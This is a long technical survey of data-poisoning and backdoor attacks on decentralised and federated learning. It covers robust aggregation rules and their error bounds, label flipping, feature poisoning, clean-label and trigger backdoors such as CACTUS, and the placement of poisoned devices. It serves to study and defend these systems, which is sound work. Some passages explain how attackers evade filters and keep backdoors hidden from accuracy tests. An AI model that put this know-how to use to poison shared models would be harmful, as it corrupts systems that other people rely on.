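- **Clipped gossip** also shortens the differences from the device's own model, but weights them with the mixing matrix. With equal weights the result is again 1.14.

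Trimmed mean, FABA and IOS need an estimate of how many neighbours are poisoned. The clipping rules need a threshold instead, and under them a poisoned neighbour always keeps some influence.

All five rules share a property that Peng and colleagues use to analyse them together. Let ȳ be some weighted average of the honest models that a device holds, its own included. The rule's output must satisfy

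‖output − ȳ‖ ≤ r · max ‖yⱼ − ȳ‖

where the maximum runs over those honest models yⱼ, and r is a constant that depends on the rule and the share of poisoned inputs. The error must stay in proportion to the spread of the honest models, however extreme the poisoned ones are. In the 2024 paper, Peng and colleagues show that no rule has this property if half or more of the inputs are poisoned. At a lower share δ, r cannot be smaller than δ/(1 − 2δ) or 1, whichever is less. The same set of messages could have come from different groups of honest devices, and a rule that cannot identify the senders has to give one answer for all of them.

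The table shows how r depends on the local contamination rate, δmax. The third column gives the weights used in ȳ. "Balanced" means the weights form a doubly stochastic matrix over the honest devices, so each honest device counts equally in the long run. The last column shows whether the rule always returns the honest model when the honest inputs are identical and in the majority.

| Rule | r grows like | Honest weights | Follows a unanimous majority |
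|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | δmax/(1 − 2δmax) | can be unbalanced | yes |
| FABA | δmax/(1 − 3δmax) | can be unbalanced | yes |
| IOS | δmax/(1 − 3δmax) | balanced | yes, if poisoned inputs have under half the weight |
| Centred clipping | √δmax | can be unbalanced | no |
| Clipped gossip | √(δmax(1 − δmax)) | balanced | no |

The clipping rules fail the majority test because any threshold above zero lets a poisoned neighbour pull the result slightly, even if all the honest neighbours have the same model. The proof for centred clipping avoids this by setting the threshold from the spread of the honest models, which a real device does not have access to.

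### When a filter discards an honest device

The shared property permits a larger error when honest models are farther apart. The three-device chain shows how this error arises. Suppose device 1 is poisoned and the honest devices, 2 and 3, have labels 0 and 1. The devices train a single model by decentralised gradient descent, with the Metropolis–Hastings weights and a very small step size. The best shared parameter for the two honest devices is 0.5.

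With plain averaging, all three devices settle at the mean of the three labels. Suppose instead that device 2 uses a trimmed mean, which with three inputs returns the middle one. Devices 1 and 3 have only two inputs each, too few to trim, and continue to average. Direct calculation gives these results:

| Device 1's label | Plain averaging | Error | Trimmed mean at device 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
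| 5 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.50 |

With a label of 5, device 2 ends up discarding device 1's model and adopting device 3's. The error stays at 0.25 however far the attacker raises the label. This error remains because device 3's data now count three times as heavily as device 2's. With a label of 0, devices 1 and 2 agree and device 3 is the outlier. Device 2 ignores device 3's model, and the correct label of 1 does not affect the shared parameter. Device 2 cannot detect the attack because an honest device with label 0 would have sent the same messages as device 1.

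According to Peng and colleagues, FABA discards an honest model only if the distance between the average of the poisoned models and the honest average is at most 1/(1 − 2u) times the largest deviation of an honest model from the honest average, where u is the share of poisoned models among those remaining. With one poisoned device in ten, the factor is 1.25. If honest data are similar, a device with flipped labels is normally much farther away than that, and FABA discards the right model. If each device holds its own class, the poisoned model's distance from the honest average is about equal to the largest honest deviation, and the protection fails.

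In their server experiments, they measured the loss of accuracy by training a small neural network on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, with ten devices. One device flipped labels from b to 9 − b, as before, but flipped each one only with a set probability. They divided the digits among the devices using a Dirichlet distribution; a lower value of its parameter concentrates each digit on fewer devices. The table gives some of the test accuracies, in per cent, including those for LFighter, a defence against label flipping that groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser group.

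| Dirichlet parameter | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| 5 | all | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | none | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 93.7 | 92.3 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.03 | all | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
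| 0.01 | none | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

The rows with no flipped labels show how much the defences reduce performance when there is no attack. With the most uneven data, FABA scores nearly 8 percentage points below the mean, and trimmed mean scores more than 14 points below it. One would expect losses of this size if the filter removed the main source of examples of a digit.

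Flipping more labels can help the filter. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05, FABA's accuracy is 85.7 per cent when the attacker flips 60 per cent of the poisoned device's labels, and 93.9 per cent when the attacker flips 80 per cent. The heavier attack probably makes the poisoned gradient stand out, so FABA discards it instead of an honest one. An attacker who knows the network uses such a filter may therefore do more harm by flipping fewer labels.

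The mean leads at every flipping rate only when the parameter is 0.01, the tested setting with the most uneven data. When all the poisoned device's labels are false, the best filter beats the mean by about 11 points at 0.1, and LFighter still beats it at 0.03.

### Error bounds on a graph

The 2026 paper by Peng and colleagues extends the comparison from a server to a graph. It measures the learning error as the squared length of the gradient of the honest devices' average loss. The researchers evaluate this gradient at the average of the honest models, and take the mean over all K iterations. An error of zero means that the honest devices have reached a point where their average loss is flat. Their analysis makes four assumptions:

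- The honest devices' average loss has a lower limit.
- Every device's gradient, honest or poisoned, changes at most in proportion to the change in its parameters.
- The heterogeneity H is finite.
- The disturbance D is finite.

For plain averaging with doubly stochastic weights, the error that remains after many iterations is at most 4δ²D², where δ is the global contamination rate. The main step of the proof uses the earlier observation that the mean of all the models changes only through the average of all the gradients. When the models are nearly equal, honest devices contribute a share 1 − δ of this average and poisoned devices a share δ. The average then differs from the honest average by δ times the gap between the poisoned and honest gradients, so the difference is at most δD.

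The graph affects only how quickly the devices agree, not that final error. Its effect appears in terms that shrink in proportion to 1/K, though on a poorly connected graph those terms may take many iterations to become small. The bound also doesn't require an honest majority, but it grows with δ and is not very informative when most devices are poisoned.

The bound for robust aggregators does not use D, so it holds even if poisoned gradients are very large. It depends on the graph instead. Let M be the matrix of honest weights behind the averages ȳ, and let p be the list of weights that the honest devices have in the long run if they mix repeatedly with M. Two numbers describe M. The first, q, is the largest total difference between any row of M and p, and is smaller on well-connected graphs. The second, β, is the total difference between p and equal weights, and is zero for IOS and clipped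 gossip. The remaining error is then of the order of

( r²/(1 − q − 4r)² + β² ) H²

provided that q is below 1 and r is below (1 − q)/4.

These conditions are hard to meet. Each row of M has entries only for a device and its honest neighbours, and by the definition of q, these devices must together hold more than half of the long-run weight. If the weights are balanced, every honest device's neighbourhood, counting the device itself, must therefore contain more than half of all the honest devices. A long line or ring cannot satisfy this. Even on a dense graph, r may be too large. The theorem requires r to be below 1/4 on any graph, but the value the 2024 paper proves for FABA is 2δmax/(1 − 3δmax), which is 1/3 at a local rate of 1/9. A sharper analysis of FABA might give a smaller value. Robust aggregators have no guarantee outside these conditions, but they may still work.

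The researchers also prove lower bounds. For any rule that has the shared property and follows a unanimous majority, they construct a network and data on which the error is at least δmax² min(D, H)²/8. In their smallest example four honest devices are all linked to one another, and each is also linked to two of four poisoned devices. They compare two cases:

- All the honest devices hold class 1 and all the poisoned devices hold class 2.
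- Two honest devices hold class 2, and every other device, honest or poisoned, holds class 1.

In both cases each honest device has four models trained on class 1 and two trained on class 2. A rule whose output depends only on the set of models gives the same result both times, and by the majority property that result is the class 1 model. This is right in the first case, but in the second it ignores half of the honest devices, because the poisoned devices have turned an even split into a majority for class 1.

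A similar construction on a fully linked graph gives a lower bound of δ² min(D, H)²/8 for plain averaging. When the data are heterogeneous enough that D and H are of the same order, the upper and lower bounds agree up to constants, and the error is of order δ²H² for plain averaging and δmax²H² for the best majority-following rule. IOS achieves δmax²H² when δmax and q are small enough. Trimmed mean and FABA have no matching upper bound, because their honest weights can be unbalanced. The lower bound for majority-following rules does not cover the clipping rules. The upper bound for clipped gossip is proportional to δmax rather than δmax², which is worse when δmax is small.

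Under these bounds, plain averaging has the advantage when the global rate is below the local rate, which an attacker can often arrange by choosing which devices to poison. However, the bounds describe worst cases, and for plain averaging with D equal to H, the upper bound is 32 times the lower. The squared local rate is only 1.2 times the squared global rate on the two-castle graph and 11 times on the fan graph, so the bounds alone do not establish which method is better on either graph.

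If every device is linked to every other, the two rates are equal and the setting is equivalent to learning with a server. Under strong heterogeneity, the 2024 error bounds are still smaller for the mean as contamination rises. The mean's error grows like δ²H², while trimmed mean has an extra factor of 1/(1 − 2δ)² and FABA has an extra factor of 1/(1 − 3δ)². With 30 per cent of devices poisoned (δ = 0.3), these factors are about 6 and 100.

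### Experiments on three graphs

Peng and colleagues tested the rules on networks of ten devices, one of them poisoned by reversing all its labels. They used the two-castle and fan graphs described earlier, and a line graph in which the poisoned device separates the honest devices into two groups. On each graph they trained softmax regression on MNIST and a deep image network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes. They divided the data at random, mildly unevenly (a Dirichlet parameter of 1), or by class, so that each device held a different digit from MNIST or a different ten classes from CIFAR-100. They also ran plain averaging without an attack for comparison.

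They plot the accuracies as curves and describe the results by rank:

| Graph | Random division | Mildly uneven | Separate classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-castle | all rules close to the attack-free result | FABA and IOS best | most rules lose accuracy; averaging among the best |
| Line | all rules close to the attack-free result | all rules lose accuracy | averaging best; trimmed mean, FABA, IOS and LFighter drop sharply |
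| Fan | robust rules such as IOS ahead of averaging | robust rules begin to lose accuracy | averaging best; trimmed mean, FABA and IOS drop sharply |

The left-hand columns also fit the theory. When the data are similar, H is small, so a robust aggregator has a small error, but the error of averaging depends on D, which stays large. A further test on the two-castle graph used a larger network (ResNet34) and a more varied set of photographs (Tiny-ImageNet). Averaging did worse than the robust rules when the data were divided randomly or mildly unevenly. With separate classes, it came second, slightly behind a robust rule called RFA.

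Averaging does well on the line because a poisoned device still follows the protocol, so its models carry information from honest devices. Rejecting those models discards that information too. In the three-device chain, suppose device 2 is poisoned with label 0 and the honest end devices have labels 0 and 1. Under plain averaging, all three settle at 1/3 because device 2 passes on what it learns from each end. If the end devices rejected device 2's models, they would train alone and finish at 0 and 1.

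When each device holds images of only one digit, no aggregator can repair all the damage from a poisoned device. The only training images of that device's digit carry false labels, so the model cannot learn to recognise the digit from honest devices. This causes errors on about one test image in ten, and helps to explain why every method in the 2024 server experiments stayed below the attack-free result in this setting.

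The ranking changed little when the researchers varied the size of the attack. On the two-castle graph with separate classes, averaging was among the top three rules both when they raised the number of poisoned devices from one to three out of ten and when they enlarged the network to 20 and 30 devices with one poisoned. In the server experiments, Peng and colleagues also tried an attack that changes each label to the class that the current model rates least probable. Averaging was again the best rule when each device held its own class, but it was visibly less accurate than the other rules in softmax regression on randomly divided data.

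### Conditions for relying on plain averaging

The case for averaging depends on D being limited, which in turn depends on what the attacker can control. In the 2024 paper's example, users of an organisation's email system mark spam as legitimate. They can change labels but not the training software or the messages it sends. D has no limit if the attacker can make a device Byzantine by controlling its software, or can enlarge the features. In *FedSharp*, a study of Byzantine devices on a ring, Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues (2026) note that false models bias an average in proportion to the weight they receive. Robust aggregators are designed to prevent this, and the results on label flipping do not justify removing them where such an attack is possible.

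A defender who cannot rule out Byzantine devices faces a conflict when data are uneven, because honest updates from unusual data can resemble malicious ones, as Sinha and colleagues point out. Rules that limit a neighbour's influence without discarding its model, as some coupling penalties do, are a possible compromise. In the server table, with no attack and the most uneven data, centred clipping scores 3 points below mean aggregation, while FABA scores 8 points below.

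The theory for graphs also assumes that each device computes its gradient on all its data at every step. In practice, devices usually use small random batches, which add noise. The 2024 paper analyses such batches for learning with a server. With momentum, which averages each device's recent gradients, the remaining error is still of the order of δ²D². Without momentum, the error has an additional term δ²σ², where σ² is the variance of the batch gradients. No corresponding proof exists for graphs, although the experiments with deep networks used batches of 32 images and gave similar rankings.

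The graphs in these experiments have at most 30 devices, far fewer than a network of phones would have, and at most three are poisoned. Both papers also measure overall accuracy, but an attacker who wants only to pass spam off as legitimate mail could succeed with little effect on it. The bound on the learning error does not show which class is affected.

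## Altered features: more weight, clean labels and triggers

In the three-device chain, a false label changes the parameter that best fits device 1's data. A false feature can do the same, and it can also give device 1's data more weight in the network. An attacker can also alter features without changing any labels, and can use features to plant a backdoor trigger.

### Why larger features carry more weight

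So far every feature in the chain has been 1. If device i has feature xᵢ, its loss is (yᵢ − xᵢwᵢ)², which equals

xᵢ²(tᵢ − wᵢ)², with tᵢ = yᵢ/xᵢ

The target tᵢ is the parameter that fits the device's example exactly, and xᵢ² is the weight of that target in the total loss. The label affects only the target, but the feature affects both the target and its weight.

Suppose an attacker multiplies both device 1's feature and its label by 10. The target stays the same, so device 1 would learn the same parameter if it trained alone, but its weight rises from 1 to 100. With very strong coupling, the devices settle on the weighted average of their targets, and device 1's share of that average rises from 1/3 to 100/102, or 0.98. The extra weight does no harm while the target is correct, but it magnifies the damage if the attacker also shifts the target. The table gives the leverage of device 1's target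 over the honest devices, calculated from the same equations as before.

| α | Device 2, feature 1 | Device 2, feature 10 | Device 3, feature 1 | Device 3, feature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.398 | 0.125 | 0.199 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.625 | 0.225 | 0.469 |
| 10 | 0.323 | 0.826 | 0.293 | 0.751 |
| no limit | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.333 | 0.980 |

Weak coupling limits this attack. Even an enormous feature can at most fix device 1's parameter at its target, and device 2 still balances that parameter against its own data. The attack's leverage over device 2 therefore stays below α(1 + α)/(1 + 3α + α²), which is 0.4 at α = 1 and approaches 1 as α grows.

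The total damage is no longer fixed either, because adding the devices' equations now gives Σᵢ xᵢ²wᵢ = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ. When device 1's feature is 10, a one-unit error in its target shifts the sum of the three parameters by 1.59 at α = 1 and by 2.56 at α = 10. A false label alone always shifts an honest device by less than half the error, but at α = 10 this attack shifts both honest devices by more than 75 per cent of it.

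The attacker must also be able to use large labels. When the feature is 10, the label has to be wrong by 10 units to move the target by one. Per unit of label error, the leverage at very strong coupling falls from 1/3 to about 0.10.

### When a flipped label does more harm

If labels can only be 1 or −1, a larger feature moves the target towards zero, so an attacker cannot combine a large feature with a large false target. Suppose all three devices start with feature 1 and label 1, so every parameter is 1. The table compares three ways of corrupting device 1.

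| Change to device 1 | Its target | Its weight | Device 2 at α = 1 | Device 3 at α = 1 | All devices, very strong coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipped to −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Feature multiplied by 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Feature multiplied by −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

At α = 1, flipping the label does more damage than making the feature ten times larger, and no positive feature can push device 2 below 0.6. Above about α = 4, the tenfold feature does more harm to both honest devices. If the attacker can also change the feature's sign, the label flip has no advantage even at α = 1, because a feature of −1 has exactly the same effect and a feature of −1.6 brings device 2 down to 0.47.

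Which kind of attack is worse therefore depends on the permitted range of labels, the permitted range and sign of features, and the coupling strength. Rejecting any feature larger than B in size limits the weight of each example to B².

### Searching for the worst features

In real models, which have many parameters, the features of a poisoned example also determine the direction in which it moves those parameters. For a linear model, the gradient on one example is 2(x·w − y)x, which always points along the feature vector x or opposite to it. Changing the label can only rescale or reverse this gradient, whereas changing the features can turn it in any direction. The attacker then has to find the most harmful direction.

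*Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to do this for coupled models. It attacks federated multi-task learning, in which each device trains its own linear model. The training objective includes the penalty tr(WΩWᵀ), where the columns of W are the devices' parameters and the matrix Ω describes how the devices are related. If Ω is the graph Laplacian, this penalty is the squared coupling used in the chain. However, the attacked system learns Ω as well as W, and a central machine can compute Ω.

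The attack solves one optimisation problem inside another. In the inner problem, the devices train on their clean data together with the examples the attacker has injected. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses those examples to make the resulting models perform as badly as possible on the clean data of certain target devices. After each round of training, the algorithm moves the injected features slightly in the direction that raises the targets' loss, and shortens any feature vector longer than a set limit. The injected labels are random at the start and never change, so they need not be correct.

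The algorithm finds the direction with a formula that multiplies by the entry of Ω for the attacked device and the target device. As written, the formula gives no direction when that entry is zero, even if damage could reach the target through a third device, as it does from device 1 to device 3 in the chain. Stronger indirect attacks may therefore exist.

Sun and colleagues distinguish three situations. In a direct attack, the attacker injects data into the target devices themselves. In an indirect attack, the attacker can reach only other devices, and the damage has to travel through the coupling. A hybrid attack uses some of both. They tested these on the following data:

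- **Endoscopy:** 19,537 images, divided among six clinics, which the models classify as healthy or showing a lesion.
- **Activity:** phone sensor readings from 30 people, from which the models detect whether a person is sitting.
- **Landmines:** 14,820 radar samples from 29 regions.
- **Parkinson's disease:** 5,875 observations of 42 patients, with two symptom scores to predict.

They randomly chose half of the devices as targets and injected examples equal to 20 per cent of the clean data on each attacked device. The table gives average errors on the target devices over ten runs. The first three rows are percentages of wrong classifications, and the last two are root-mean-square errors in the symptom scores. "Random direct" means the attacker injected random examples into the targets.

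| Data | No attack | Random direct | Direct | Indirect | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 6.9 | 7.7 | 28.6 | 7.3 | 16.2 |
| Activity | 2.6 | 3.3 | 29.4 | 3.4 | 17.8 |
| Landmines | 5.7 | 6.0 | 13.6 | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Parkinson's, total score | 6.3 | 13.7 | 44.9 | 7.8 | 22.0 |
| Parkinson's, motor score | 4.1 | 11.5 | 33.0 | 6.9 | 17.0 |

The striking direct results measure the harm that poisoned data do to the device holding them. Only the indirect column measures harm to honest devices, whose classification errors rose by less than two percentage points even though half of the network was poisoned. This fits the chain's behaviour under weak coupling. Sun and colleagues set the coupling parameter to 0.001 throughout, so the experiment cannot show how the harm to honest devices changes with coupling strength.

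They attribute the indirect results to the learned relations between devices, which were strong between attacked and target devices in the landmine data and weak in the Parkinson's data. The classification results fit this explanation, since the indirect attack did the most harm on the landmine data. The regression results fit it less well. The error for the Parkinson's motor score rose by two thirds, while the landmine error rose by less than a third, although the two kinds of error are not directly comparable.

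Two years later, *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) adopts the distinction between direct and indirect attacks and observes that the vast majority of published attacks are direct.

### One example can be enough

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, studied personal models coupled to a shared model on a server. This is effectively a star-shaped graph whose central node has no data of its own. For linear regression with squared coupling, they prove that an attacker who can freely choose features can move the shared model to any value by injecting one example.

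The construction has three steps:

1. The attacker works out g, the sum of the honest devices' gradients on the shared model if it were already at the desired value.
2. The attacker finds the personal model that its own device must hold to cancel g through the coupling.
3. The attacker injects an example with feature vector g and a label exactly one unit below that personal model's prediction.

The loss gradient on this example then equals g, which balances the coupling and keeps the attacker's device at the required model. Changing the label alone could not do this, because the example's gradient has to point in the direction of g.

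The feature vector's length grows in proportion to the number of devices, and the label grows with the square of that number. As Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge, a basic outlier check could catch such an example. The attacker could instead use many examples with features of ordinary size, but the number needed grows with the square of the number of devices. A limit on feature size therefore forces the attacker to use more examples but does not rule out the attack.

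They also tested a version for classification on MNIST, with ten honest users holding 60,000 images between them. The attacker wanted the shared model to classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attacker generated random images close to the boundaries where the classes are equally probable, because labels there are most useful for learning where the boundaries should lie. It then labelled the images with its own model. It needed 2,000 images, 3.3 per cent of the honest total, to relabel the digits completely, but these images had pixel values outside the normal range. An equally effective attack with valid pixel values needed far more images.

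Farhadkhani and colleagues also prove a more general equivalence between false data and false messages. It requires convex losses and a system in which any user who supplies enough honest data ends up with their own preferred model. If an attacker can steer the shared model to some value by sending false gradients that converge, they can also use false data to bring the model as close to that value as they like. The false data can be ordinary random inputs labelled by the attacker's model, as long as there are enough of them. Choosing the features mainly reduces the amount of data required.

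This is consistent with the limit on flipped labels in softmax regression, which applies when each device averages its loss over its examples, so that adding examples does not increase the device's weight. Farhadkhani and colleagues add up the losses instead, so a device with more examples counts for more. An attacker with unlimited false data can exploit a summed loss in much the same way as an attacker with unlimited features exploits squared loss.

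### Attacks that leave the labels alone

Jung uses "clean-label" loosely, for any attack that alters features but not the recorded labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey of attacks on image models, uses the term strictly, requiring also that the label still be correct for the altered input, so that a person examining the example would agree with it. Multiplying a feature by 10 while leaving the label at 1 is clean-label only in the loose sense.

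In decentralised learning, an attacker who owns a device has little obvious reason to keep its labels clean, because the neighbours never see the data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about attackers in federated learning. Clean labels matter when the attacker can reach the inputs but not the labelling, for example by interfering with a sensor whose readings a trusted annotator labels later. They also matter if the device's owner checks the data before training.

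In vehicle networks, for example, cars broadcast short safety messages about their position, speed and acceleration, and a classifier has to separate genuine messages from falsified ones. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) studies such a classifier, trained across vehicles that average their models over a changing communication graph. On each compromised vehicle, the attacker takes 10 per cent of the genuine messages and overwrites their most informative features with extreme values, above the 99th percentile, that are typical of falsified messages, but keeps the label "benign". The classifier learns to treat those values as harmless, so falsified messages containing them can pass as genuine.

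The attack succeeded more often as more vehicles were compromised, while accuracy on unaltered messages stayed nearly constant. Whether the labels remain correct is debatable, however, because a message with an invented speed or position may no longer be benign.

The defence proposed by Sagduyu and colleagues looks for exactly this mismatch between features and labels. It scores each message labelled benign on five signs:

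- whether the message is closer to typical falsified messages than to typical genuine ones;
- how many of its features have extreme values;
- how many of the 11 most similar messages have the label "malicious";
- how badly the current model fits its label;
- whether near-identical copies exist.

The check then relabels the most suspicious messages as malicious and discards some of the others. This kept the attack's success rate low without reducing accuracy on clean messages. Each vehicle runs the check on its own data before training, so it can stop an attacker who has tampered only with the data, but not one who controls the vehicle's software and can switch it off. Neighbouring vehicles cannot run the check themselves because they have no access to the data.

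### Triggers and what test accuracy misses

The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly.

A small extension of the chain shows why the two can be unrelated. Each model gets a second parameter vᵢ, which multiplies a feature z, so that the prediction is xᵢwᵢ + zvᵢ. In all the honest data z is 0, so the honest losses do not depend on v. The attacker adds one example to device 1, with x = 0, z = 1 and label 5. Only (5 − v₁)² and the coupling now depend on v, and both are zero when v₁ = v₂ = v₃ = 5, so all three devices learn v = 5 for any α above zero.

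The false label has a leverage of 1 over every honest device's second parameter, at any distance and on any connected graph. Weak coupling only slows the spread of this influence. The parameters wᵢ do not change, so every prediction on clean data stays exactly the same and no test on clean data can detect the change. But any input with z = 1 now gets a prediction that is 5 units too high.

Having data that contain the trigger protects a device. If each honest device also had one example with x = 0, z = 1 and the correct label 0, the second parameter would behave like the original chain, with leverages of 0.25 and 0.125 at α = 1. A penalty on large parameters helps much less. With 0.01vᵢ² added to each device's loss, device 3 still has v = 4.7 at α = 1. A filter that follows a unanimous majority would stop this simple attack if every model started with v = 0, because the honest devices would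 stay at 0.

The trigger in this example came with a false label. Clean-label backdoors instead put the trigger on correctly labelled examples of the attacker's target class. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) explains that this is harder because the rest of the example fits its label, so the model can learn to predict the label largely without the trigger.

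An attacker can also plant a trigger without altering features, by relabelling examples that already share a characteristic. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) is about auditing training labels for such label-only backdoors. These backdoors may be weaker because a naturally occurring characteristic can also appear in honest devices' data, with correct labels that counteract the false ones. An attacker who changes features can instead choose a trigger that honest devices have never encountered.

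Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) used a natural trigger in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, where they aimed to make an image classifier label green cars as birds. Their image collection contains only 30 green cars, so a model that got every one wrong would lose almost no overall accuracy. Artificial triggers can also have little effect on test accuracy. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) found that a pixel trigger planted by 30 per cent of the devices in a server-based system worked on 22 per cent of triggered images, while clean accuracy was at most 0.8 percentage points lower.

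### CACTUS: natural triggers without a server

Repeated averaging between neighbours can erase a backdoor whose trigger looks different in every example, such as a cough that may come early or late in a recording, or sunglasses that may sit anywhere in a photograph. In *CACTUS*, Feng and Stiller (2026) designed a backdoor attack for decentralised learning that is meant to survive this averaging. The attack works on the network's internal representation, the list of numbers that the earlier layers produce from an input and the last layer uses to classify it.

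1. Before training, the attacker prepares pairs of examples from the target class, one clean and one with the trigger added. Both keep the correct label, and a mask records where the trigger is.
2. During training, each malicious device measures how the trigger changes the representation. For speech and tabular data it takes the difference between the two versions. For text and images it also uses the mask to separate the trigger's effect from the rest of the example.
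3. It adds this change to the representations of clean examples from other classes and trains the network to assign the results to the target class. Except with images, it first averages the change over several pairs, so that the individual positions of the trigger matter less.
4. It sends the resulting model to its neighbours in the normal way.

The labels in the data are clean, but step 3, like a false label, teaches the network to give the wrong class to an altered example. It also requires control of the training procedure, so under the definitions used here these devices are Byzantine, not merely poisoned, even though the models they send their neighbours look ordinary. The results therefore do not show what altered features could achieve on a device that otherwise follows the protocol.

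Feng and Stiller tested four kinds of data:

- **Speech:** a cough added to recordings of the word "stop", in a system that recognises spoken commands.
- **Text:** phrases about sources or reporting added to titles of Reddit posts labelled as having a Russian point of view on the war in Ukraine.
- **Tabular data:** five measurements of a small computer's behaviour moved towards their normal values, in a system that detects malware.
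- **Images:** sunglasses added to faces with black hair, in a system that classifies hair colour.

In the main experiment, three of ten devices were malicious, every device was linked to every other, and the honest devices had similar data. Training lasted 20 rounds. The researchers compared CACTUS with five earlier attacks under plain averaging and eight robust aggregators. One of the robust aggregators, Krum, keeps only the model closest to the others. The table gives attack success rates on honest devices, in per cent. The last column shows the highest average that any earlier attack achieved.

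| Data | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | Krum | CACTUS, average of nine rules | Best earlier attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 95.4 | 95.5 | 0.5 | 51.2 | 1.8 |
| Text | 78.2 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 71.1 | 76.1 |
| Tabular | 46.0 | 42.4 | 7.7 | 25.7 | 23.2 |
| Images | 32.4 | 40.2 | 2.6 | 20.3 | 14.2 |

The averages hide large differences between rules. CACTUS averaged 51 per cent on speech, but it succeeded on more than 85 per cent of triggered inputs under five rules and on less than 2 per cent under the other four. Trimmed mean gave no protection on speech, even though it would have stopped the trigger in the chain. This may be because honest neural networks differ from one another in all their parameters, which lets an attacker push the parameters slightly but persistently in one direction.

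Speech is also the only case where the new design made a dramatic difference. On text, several earlier attacks worked about as well or better. Feng and Stiller do not report how often a model trained without an attack assigns triggered inputs to the target class. This omission matters most for the text and tabular tests, where the trigger may be evidence for that class. For example, malware with more normal measurements should be harder to detect even for a model trained without an attack.

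Clean accuracy would not have revealed the attack on speech, because it was 96.26 per cent with three malicious devices and 96.35 per cent without an attack. Averaged over the nine rules, the attack's success rate on speech rose from 1 per cent with one malicious device in ten to 51 per cent with three, 82 per cent with five and 99 per cent with seven. Under plain averaging with three malicious devices, the backdoor worked on 4 per cent of triggered inputs after five rounds, 31 per cent after ten and 95 per cent after twenty.

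Uneven data weakened the attack but also damaged the model. When the speech data were divided with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, average success fell to 11 per cent and clean accuracy to 65 per cent. When the network grew from ten devices to 50 with the same share of malicious devices, success fell to 6 per cent on speech data but rose slightly, to 30 per cent, on tabular data.

Krum is less secure on speech than it appears from the table. When the malicious devices limited their updates to 1.25 times the size of an honest update, the attack's success rate rose from 0.5 to 34 per cent under Krum but fell to 0.7 per cent or less under every other rule. No version of the attack succeeded against every rule, but an attacker who knows which rule the network uses can choose the version accordingly. The success rate also depended on the communication graph, averaging only 15 per cent on speech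 when the devices were connected in a ring.

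## Where the poisoned devices sit in the graph

An attacker who can corrupt only a few devices also has to choose which ones. A central device has many neighbours, or well-connected ones, so its errors reach much of the network quickly. The attacker can instead corrupt devices that are spread out, so that more honest devices are near a corrupted one. These aims can conflict because the most central devices in a graph are often neighbours.

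### Centrality and spread

Several measures of centrality appear in the research on placement:

- **Degree** is the number of neighbours a device has.
- **Eigenvector centrality** gives each device a score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, so a device scores highly if its neighbours do.
- **PageRank**, which search engines first used to rank web pages, is similar, but each device divides its score equally among its neighbours. A link from a device with many neighbours therefore counts for less.
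- **Betweenness** measures how often a device lies on the shortest path between two others.

Centrality and spread can conflict only when there are at least two poisoned devices, so this example uses a longer chain of six devices, with squared coupling, α = 1 and feature 1 at every device. The attacker raises the labels of two devices by one unit each. The parameters then rise by two units in total, wherever the two devices are, but their position determines how much of that rise occurs at the honest devices. The values in the table come from the leverage formula for chains.

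| Poisoned devices | Position | Total shift in the poisoned devices | Total shift in the honest devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | most central | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 6 | farthest apart | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 and 5 | between these extremes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Of the 15 possible pairs of poisoned devices, 2 and 5 do the most harm to honest devices. Part of the influence of devices 3 and 4 falls on each other, while devices 1 and 6 have only one link each and retain more of the error. Stronger coupling reduces the advantage of poisoning 2 and 5, and the last column approaches 1.33 in every row as α grows.

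### MaxSpAN-FL: spreading the attackers out

Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning Networks*, proposed an algorithm that chooses positions by distance. They call it MaxSpAN-FL, for "Maximally Spread-out Adversaries in a Network". Finding the set of devices with the greatest total distance between them is usually too slow, so the algorithm takes a shortcut:

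1. For n devices and m attackers, it gives every device a region of influence, made up of roughly the n/m devices nearest to it.
2. It picks the first attacker at random.
3. It adds the device whose region overlaps least with the regions of the attackers chosen so far, and repeats this until it has m attackers.

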